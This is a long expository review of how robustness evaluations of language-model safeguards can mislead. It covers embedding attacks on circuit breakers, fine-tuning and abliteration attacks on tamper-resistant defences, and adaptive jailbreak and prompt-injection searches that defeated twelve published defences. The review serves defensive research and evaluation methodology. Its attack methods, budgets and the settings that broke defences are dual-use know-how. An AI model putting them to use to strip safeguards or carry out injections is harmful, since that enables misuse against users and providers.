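Embedding attacks can also serve as a check on other tests. The model converts any text an attacker could append to a prompt into a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose those embeddings freely has at least as many options. If a model withstood a thorough embedding attack, that would be strong evidence that it would also withstand text attacks of the same form.

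*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) described a defense that seemed to work well even against an embedding attack with no size limit. The method trains a model so that harmful text produces activations pointing in a direction unrelated to the usual one, which should disrupt the answer. On a Mistral 7B model, it reduced GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% and the embedding attack's from 92.1% to 15.7%. On Llama 3 8B, the embedding attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Zou, Phan and colleagues considered this attack unrealistically strong, which made the low figures more impressive. They also tested an attack that adds a direction associated with compliance to the activations of ten layers. It succeeded on 6.2% of requests for Mistral, with the direction scaled by 0.65, and 8.7% for Llama 3, with a scale of 1.0.

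In the same results, PAIR, which is confined to text, succeeded on 23.3% of requests against the protected Mistral model, more than the embedding attack did. That should have raised doubts about the embedding attack. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request while the embedding attack only adds to it. Still, when a supposedly worst-case attack does worse than an ordinary one, the most likely explanation is that its search is weak.

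Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, confirmed this with three changes. They switched to an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, and generated an answer after every five steps, up to 20 per request. They counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

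| Embedding attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

Neither test restricted the embeddings, so the attacker limit stayed the same and only the test effort changed. The first two changes added no computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning. The last change is another case of repeated attempts raising success, and the size of the increase suggests that many of the optimised embeddings worked only part of the time.

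Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers, so its 100% success rate at this budget doesn't show that circuit breakers do nothing. They didn't rerun GCG or PAIR, though they mention early reports that hand-written jailbreaks worked. Their result refutes the claim of robustness to embedding attacks and gives some reason to suspect that the text attacks were also too weak.

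They recommend unlimited embedding attacks as a sanity check. Image researchers have a similar check, but automated text attacks can't provide one. A tester can remove the limit on the size of the changes, and if the attack's success rate is still much below 100%, the attack is probably faulty. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this check on their own models, and the unlimited attack broke all of them.

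An attack can also fail because the model lacks the information sought. *Soft Prompt Threats* tests a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model, and soft prompts raised its score to 30.9%. The attack optimised the prompts only to produce an agreeable opening that didn't contain the answer. This precaution matters because free vectors such as soft prompts can carry information themselves, so an attack optimised to produce a particular fact might supply that fact rather than retrieve it from the model.

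A more informative test would report the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks each model, relative to the size of that model's embeddings. This would distinguish between models that all fail when the budget is unlimited. Schwinn and colleagues left open whether this relative size is related to robustness, and noted that it might be useful to defenders if so.

### A real option for people who hold the weights

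Embedding attacks are a practical threat for open-weight models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that someone can use them to produce propaganda or phishing messages on consumer hardware without contacting a provider. On Llama 2, a soft prompt optimised on 130 requests succeeded on 88.8% of new requests after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards also reached 88.8%, but took 50 steps and needed more memory. The comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning would have achieved with 90 steps.

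Nobody inspects the embeddings when an attacker runs a model on a private computer, so a small ε can't represent a limit on what the attacker can do. The same person can also retrain the model, which is why *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) tests attacks on internal representations alongside fine-tuning. The threat largely doesn't apply to closed models, because their users send text and can't change the embeddings directly. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on research objectives, regard attacks on internal representations as mostly a tool for developers.

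Of the three justifications, only the one about training gives a reason for a finite ε. The worst-case check works best with no bound, and an attacker who holds the weights can make changes of any size. The published values of ε are best read as training settings, which researchers chose to make the model more robust without making it useless.

### Pixels given to language models

Epsilon still applies in its original form when a language model also accepts images. Pixel values are nearly continuous and share a scale. An ordinary user can also upload an altered image, so an attack developed on a downloaded model at least produces an input that a real service would accept.

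Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which reads both images and text. They ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps, with a bound of ε = 32/255, on 133 pairs of images and harmful requests. They give no reason for the number of steps or the bound. The bound is four times the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10 and twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose for larger photographs.

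| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Whether ε should be small depends on who supplies the image. In this test the attacker writes the harmful request and provides the image, so the changes don't need to be hidden from anyone, and any image would do. A limit based on perception makes more sense if the attacker plants an image for someone else's assistant to read and that person might look at it first. The test has no such victim, so 32/255 is just a convenient standard for comparing defences.

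The same caution applies to the 14.3% as to the original embedding results. Zou and colleagues report only one value of ε, so readers can't tell whether the attack's success rate approaches 100% as the bound grows. Schwinn and Geisler's re-evaluation covered only the text models.

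## How much fine-tuning must a safeguard withstand?

Someone who holds a model's weights can change them once so that the model complies with harmful requests from then on, instead of altering its activations every time they use it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, while attackers use it to undo a model's training to refuse or to teach it dangerous knowledge.

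A fine-tuning budget has several parts. The attacker collects examples, which may be requests with the desired answers or passages of text. The training software processes them in batches and updates the weights after each batch, which counts as one step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, so

steps = examples × epochs / batch size.

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. An attacker can update every weight or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and needs less memory. They can also repeat the run with different settings and keep the best result.

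### Ten examples and five steps

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that an attack can succeed with a small budget. They fine-tuned two chat models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm, and the table gives the share that received the highest score.

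| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The Llama runs used batches of ten, so five epochs on ten examples took five steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service, where the ten-example attack cost less than $0.20. Even harmless data weakened the models' safeguards. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

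A company that runs a fine-tuning service can limit attackers in ways the publisher of an open-weight model can't. It chooses the training algorithm, and in OpenAI's service at the time, customers controlled only their data and the number of epochs. The number of epochs mattered when the data had to look harmless. With ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. A company can also add its own safety examples. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

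A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the training data, although in 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that researchers submitted. A realistic budget for attacks on such a service depends on what gets past the screening. Someone with a downloaded model can use any data, any algorithm and any number of epochs.

### TAR and its 5,000 steps

After these results, a safeguard that survived even a few hundred fine-tuning steps would have been a large improvement. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build one with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, then adjusts the model's weights to make the attack less effective.

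The main benchmark for TAR was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% without a safeguard and 28.1% with TAR. After fine-tuning attacks in 26 different configurations, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the averages for four other safeguards ranged from 61.3% to 66.0%. TAR also lowered the model's score on subjects unrelated to the biology questions, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

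An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can keep whichever modified model works best. An average of 35.2% could mean that 25 of 26 attacks left the score at 33.8% and one restored it to 70.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report that TAR held up less well against LoRA-style attacks and some learning rates.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR along with RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful content towards random noise. They kept to the original threat models, which covered only fine-tuning, and for TAR used runs of 1,000 steps. Several small changes were enough to alter the results substantially:

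- They shuffled the training examples and repeated each attack with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling).
- They ran the same attack with a different implementation of the training software.
- They changed the training settings slightly, for example by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps and lowering it afterwards.
- They changed the template for the test questions.

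The first change alone could defeat both defences. For RepNoise, the researchers used the original model, code, data and settings, and reproduced the published result with shuffling turned off. They then turned shuffling on and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates in the original tests, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the same attack made an unprotected one. As with the embedding attacks on circuit breakers, the researchers put more effort into testing but did not raise the limit on the attacker.

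In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. Their threat model now gives the attacker "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". In the main text, they don't estimate what 500 steps would cost or explain why an attacker would stop there. They also assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the computation used for pretraining, since an attacker with that much compute could train their own model. This is a better reason for a limit, but it allows far more than 500 steps.

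Qi, Wei and colleagues accept limited claims and compare them to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes, where "TL-15" means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use this rating because they know roughly how soon a guard would arrive. But an attacker fine-tuning a model on a private computer can continue past 500 steps without being interrupted.

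### Repeated runs and the search for settings

*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had already reported in an appendix that, at the same learning rate, the defence withstood three epochs of an attack with one random seed but failed within one epoch with another. An attack also succeeded at a learning rate of 0.0003, nearly four times the highest rate in the main results. Text quality collapsed only above 0.0008, so an attacker had a range of learning rates that broke the defence and left the model usable.

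The random seed can also change which defence looks safer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, using three seeds. After 20 epochs of the same attack, RepNoise's harm scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 (lower is safer). BECON was safer with the second and third seeds, but a test using only the first would have favoured RepNoise.

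An attacker needs only one successful fine-tuning run, because they can keep the modified weights. The number of runs is therefore part of the attack budget, just as the number of attempts is when an attacker sends prompts.

Hossain and colleagues built this search into TamperBench. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful answers, fine-tuning on the same answers in French, and fine-tuning on harmless book text. For eight of the attacks, a search program tried 40 configurations per model, choosing each partly based on earlier results, so each model went through 320 fine-tuning runs. The ninth, an embedding attack, took too much computation to search and ran with fixed settings. The learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, with 16 examples per step.

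They also limited how much capability the attacker could destroy. A configuration counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this rule, the search could pick a model that agreed to everything but had become useless. In the run that maximised harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. Attackers would themselves want a capable model, so this limit is easier to justify than most in this field. The choice of 10% still affects the results, since allowing a 20% loss made some of the models more harmful.

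An automated grader scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. For all 21 models, the worst attack raised the score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reached 0.86 to 0.90. These scores include any harmfulness the models had before the attack, which was already 0.64 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. After attack, the publicly released TAR model scored 0.12 lower than its undefended counterpart, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the counterpart.

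The same study shows how the budget can determine whether a defence appears to work. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, models protected by any version of the two defences they tuned still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. A limit of 2% harmful data makes sense for an attacker hiding it from a company's screening, so Booster might be useful to a fine-tuning service, but it gives little protection to a model that anyone can download.

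### Steps, examples and tokens

TamperBench's longest runs had 1,024 steps, about twice as many as the usual test of TAR, but they didn't necessarily process more data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) collected the budgets of eleven studies, including their own, that used fine-tuning to elicit biological knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. Besides the work already mentioned, the list covers studies by Fan, Hu, Che, Łucki, Qian and Muhamed, each with colleagues, and by Deeb and Roger. The last column of the table gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats, which is the product of the two columns before it.

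| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
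| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but processed one example per step instead of up to 128. Tamirisa and colleagues' attack on TAR therefore processed up to 21 times as many examples in total. Multiplying steps by batch size gives an upper bound, because the comparison lists each study's maximum steps and maximum batch size separately, and the two may come from different runs. The total for *Deep Ignorance* itself is exactly 160,000 examples, from two epochs of 80,000.

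The table also records how long the researchers trained, which can be much longer than an attack needed to succeed. The entry for TAR is from the revised paper. The 5,000 steps in the first version would have put TAR second.

Examples vary in size too. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* processed 305 million tokens, or about 1,900 per example, because its examples were long stretches of scientific text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used single requests with answers. The number of distinct examples is a fair measure of how much data an attacker has to collect, and the number of tokens multiplied by the size of the model measures the computation, but the number of steps measures neither.

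The number of steps is a better guide to how far the weights can move, but only in combination with the learning rate. AdamW, a common optimiser, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. At the learning rate of 0.00002 used in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps could therefore move a weight by about 0.2, while TamperBench's largest settings, 1,024 steps at 0.001, could move it by about 1. By this measure, TamperBench's budget is about five times as large, although it has a tenth as many steps and examples.

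Mixing units can exaggerate the gap between what developers claim and what outsiders find. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, whereas other researchers' tests find that the best safeguards withstand only several hundred *steps*. But 500 steps with a batch size of 64 process 32,000 examples, so the two figures needn't conflict. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that paper, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. The history of TAR suggests that part of the gap is real.

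### Removing the knowledge before training

The largest budget in the table is for a safeguard that filters training data, whereas TAR tries to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

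The researchers attacked the models trained on filtered data by fine-tuning them for two epochs on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. They ran this attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, and each run took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. They report that the filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models.

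This test is long but narrow, because all four runs used the same learning rate, batch size and data, whereas TamperBench ran 40 trials per attack to search for effective settings. Before the re-evaluation, TAR's developers had tested 28 attacks and still missed the ones that broke it. TamperBench doesn't show whether a wider search would break models trained to be ignorant, because Hossain and colleagues tested only models trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues also mention that OpenAI found a version of filtering ineffective on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the method's effectiveness may depend heavily on how developers implement it.

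An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without any training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. They point out that a person who can find the right paper may not gain much from a model that answers questions about it.

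Filtering helped much less when the aim was to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models, one of which other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Five steps can be enough for one attack and 10,000 too few for another partly because some attacks have to teach the model new knowledge. Llama 2 already knew how to answer most of the requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested, so their attack only had to stop it from refusing, whereas the 10,000-step attack had to teach the filtered models biology.

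### Attacks with no training steps

If a model still has the knowledge, an attacker may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. One of their attacks, abliteration, edits the weights to remove a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. It requires running the model on some sample prompts, but no training.

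On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by SEAM, and from 5% to 26% for one protected by TAR. With neither defence, the rate reached 85%. TAR helped considerably here, even though Kuo and colleagues trained it against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original version of TAR.

The budget in these tests is the number of edited models. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of each model, varying the layers edited and the strength of the edit, and counted a request as broken if any version complied. The table shows how much the number of versions matters for SEAM on the same requests. For the second row, they first used a separate set of requests to find the versions that worked best.

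| Versions of the SEAM model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
| Chosen by a preliminary test | 58% | 69% | 70% | 72% | 73% |

An attacker who runs the preliminary test once can then use a single version that answers 58% of requests. An attacker who keeps all 96 versions and tries each request on every one can get answers to 73%. Both are possible on a private computer, but 58% is a much better measure of what one convenient, reusable model can do.

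The effort needed to remove a safeguard by fine-tuning is therefore only an upper limit on the effort needed to defeat it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

### How many steps would matter to an attacker?

Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of fine-tuning steps are a meaningful barrier, because such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The timings in *Deep Ignorance* support the cost estimate better than the time estimate. Its attack ran at about 590 steps an hour, so 3,000 steps would take about five hours on two H200 GPUs. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, 3,000 steps would cost about $30 and the full 10,000 about $100. Trying 40 configurations at 10,000 steps each would cost about $4,000. Shorter training examples would make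 each step faster.

The 10,000 steps take about 13 million TFLOPs by the formula for training, as much computation as 35 full GCG attacks on a model of similar size, but the fine-tuned model can then answer any number of requests. An attacker can also publish the modified weights, so that people who download them don't have to repeat the fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard meant to protect against ordinary users therefore has to withstand fine-tuning by the most determined person willing to share the modified weights.

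The pretraining limit of Tamirisa and colleagues suggests roughly how large a demanding budget would be. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. To force an attacker to use 1% of the pretraining tokens, a safeguard would have to withstand about 180,000 steps of the same size. For a model this small, that would still cost the attacker less than $2,000 at the same rental price. The same percentage would be a much greater obstacle for a frontier model, where pretraining takes far more computation.

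However, training data may be scarcer for attackers than computation. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining data could hold attackers back. Ten harmful examples are easy to write, but the biology attack relied on a collection of 24,453 documents that its owners share only with registered users. Developers might learn more from a budget measured in expert documents, or in hours of an expert's time, than from one measured in training steps.

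The attacker can also choose another model. On the harder multiple-choice version of the biology test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%, while even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 43.2%. An attacker seeking that knowledge would have little reason to spend even $100 fine-tuning the filtered one. A safeguard can't raise an attacker's costs above the price of the best alternative, so the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands matters most when a model has dangerous abilities that no other open-weight model has.

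A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does this by testing models before and after removing their safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A larger budget is always more informative for this purpose, so the developer has no reason to stop while a safeguard still holds.

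In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. O'Brien and colleagues note that the OpenAI study describes extensive fine-tuning but doesn't give the number of examples, batch size or number of steps. Without these, readers can't compare the attack with those in the table above or judge how close it came to the worst case.

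## When is a failed attack evidence of robustness?

When a safeguard survives a long fine-tuning run, or a model refuses a thousand adversarial prompts, the low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the model is robust or that the search was too weak to find an attack that exists.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to weigh the two explanations. Let q₁ be the probability that a test produces a harmful answer if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the same probability if the model is acceptably safe. A failed test multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

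(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If an attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, one failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks both kinds equally often, or never, a failure doesn't change the odds. To learn from a failed attack, a tester needs to know how often the same attack, with the same budget, succeeds on unsafe models.

A budget chosen to compare attacks fairly can make q₁ very small. Under the ten-step limit of Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG succeeded on only 36% of requests on Qwen3-4B, while PAIR succeeded on 98%, so GCG's result alone could make the model seem fairly robust. An equal limit helps to rank attacks, but a test of a defence should let each attack run for as long as it keeps finding successes, even if some attacks then get far more steps than others.

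### Checks from image research

By 2019, image researchers had seen most published defences fall to later attacks. Carlini and colleagues responded with a checklist, and several of its items compare attacks whose order a tester can predict:

- An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step.
- An attack that uses gradients should succeed more often than one that doesn't.
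- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that an optimised attack has missed.
- Success should rise with ε, and an attacker with no limit on ε should always win, if necessary by swapping in a picture of something else.

If a result violates one of these, the search is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a similar model without the defence, which gives a rough estimate of q₁.

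An attack meant to refute a defence's robustness claim has to stay within the ε that the designers stated. If they claim robustness up to a Euclidean distance of 1.5, an attack at a distance of 3 may be worth publishing, but it doesn't refute them. The attack can use more steps than the designers specified, because the number of steps reflects how thoroughly the defence was tested rather than a limit on the attacker. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The attack with unlimited ε is an exception to the rule about ε because it tests whether the search works, not whether the defence does.

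An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed planting a weakness and testing whether the attack finds it, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They keep the whole network except its last layer. For a given test image, they sample some points well inside the epsilon ball and others on its boundary, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Each sampled boundary point is now an adversarial example by construction, so a competent attack should find one. They also try random sampling with about as many queries, to check that the planted weakness isn't too easy to find.

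Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. A defence may still be robust if the attack used to evaluate it fails the test, but that attack's failure to break the defence is not evidence of robustness.

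### Why the unlimited attack proves less for text

Schwinn and colleagues argued in February 2025 that the check with an unlimited attacker doesn't work for chatbots, because automated attacks often fell well short of 100% success even on undefended models. The nearest equivalent of swapping the picture is to write out something harmful and ask the model to repeat it, but Rando and colleagues dismiss this as a trivial success that reveals no meaningful vulnerability. Without such tricks, nobody has an input that is certain to work. If an unlimited attack succeeds 40% of the time, the tester can't tell how much of the other 60% is due to the model's robustness and how much to the attack's weakness.

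The check that success rises with effort carries over, but it is easy to pass. ASR@B can't fall as B grows, because it counts any success so far, so even an attack that makes no use of earlier attempts will show a rising curve. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends a matched baseline, in which the tester sends the unchanged request as many times as the attack sends altered ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that several rounds of adaptive rewriting did no better than repeating the first round.

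Schwinn and colleagues suggest planting weaknesses in language models too. A developer could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester would then know that a successful input exists and wouldn't need a judge to recognise success. But the test is only informative if at least one practical attack can pass it. If the trigger is 20 random tokens and the model's outputs don't show whether a guess is getting closer, no search will find it among some 10^90 possibilities. Failing that test would be weak evidence about an attack's ability to find ordinary jailbreaks, which may be plentiful.

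### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. They tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material, such as an email, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add something to the prompt, such as markers around trusted text or a second copy of the user's request.
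- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The researchers used four kinds of search and picked the ones they expected to work best on each defence. The first was GCG, which they ran only against RPO. In the second, a reinforcement learning attack, a model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. It had 32 sessions per request and learned from them by updating its weights. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the defence's paper. In the third, an evolutionary search, Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrote the more promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.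 The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of *HarmBench* requests against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, where GCG reached 96%. It also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. MetaSecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2% for a fixed set of attacks, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Against MELON on a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of the defence and 95% when it had one.

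The table shows results for the defences that wrap around another model. The attack figures come from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The share of ordinary tasks completed covers all of AgentDojo's scenarios. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The median is the number of queries up to the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

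| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 0% | 49% |
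| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI rates leave out some scenarios that the attacker could not have completed, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.)

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence (in Kaur's terms, q₁ was zero). Testing a defence on that model with that attack would therefore have produced a perfect score, the same as with no defence.

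The headline result is an attack success rate above 90% for most defences, but the rate never got that high on GPT-5 Mini, and it was 71% against PIGuard on Gemini-2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. Their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so they expect parallel runs to help more than longer ones.

### What the original tests lacked

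Nasr and colleagues describe two common weaknesses in how designers test their own defences. Some reuse lists of attacks that worked on older models. Others run a standard algorithm such as GCG or TAP with little computation and without adapting it. The evolutionary search uses up to 800 prompts per scenario, compared with one for a fixed template.

The number of queries can't explain the whole difference, because the median successful search on Gemini-2.5 Pro took between 13 and 46 queries, well below PAIR's original limit of 90. Feedback probably mattered more than the number of queries. However, Nasr and colleagues don't report what happens if an attacker repeats the fixed template, so readers can't separate the benefit of adaptation from that of extra tries. Their search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a company might not show its customers. This extra access changes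 the threat model as well as the test effort.

Nor did every original test report a rate near zero, as PAIR's 23.3% against one of the Circuit Breakers models shows.

The human results show how easily a tester could stop too early. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with one run of an algorithm. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and against MELON no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. At a success rate of 1%, there is a 60% chance that 50 independent submissions will all fail, so a small team could easily have concluded that MELON worked.

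### Are the problems too vague to test?

Rando and colleagues see difficulties like these as a sign that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Attackers can now enter any text, and in some threat models can also change the weights. The best attacks often come from human experts, so another team can't reproduce the search by running the same code. Companies also update closed models without notice. If last month's jailbreak fails today, an outsider can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one prompt.

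An attack can also count as failed because the judge overlooked a harmful answer. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the filter removes exactly the answers that the judge would have counted as successful attacks. Harmful answers that both overlook still reach the user, but count as failed attacks. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but think worst-case robustness has barely improved.

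The retests support Rando and colleagues more on the search for attacks than on the definition of success. As they acknowledge, success is easy to verify in many prompt injection tests, such as those that check whether the agent sent the email. Designers still overestimated their defences, because a clear definition of success doesn't help much if the search is weak.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and recommended smaller problems with measurable answers, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur. They also expected few outsiders to recheck defences for language models, because it takes so much computation and effort. Nasr and colleagues rechecked 12 within the year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so smaller groups may still find the work too demanding.

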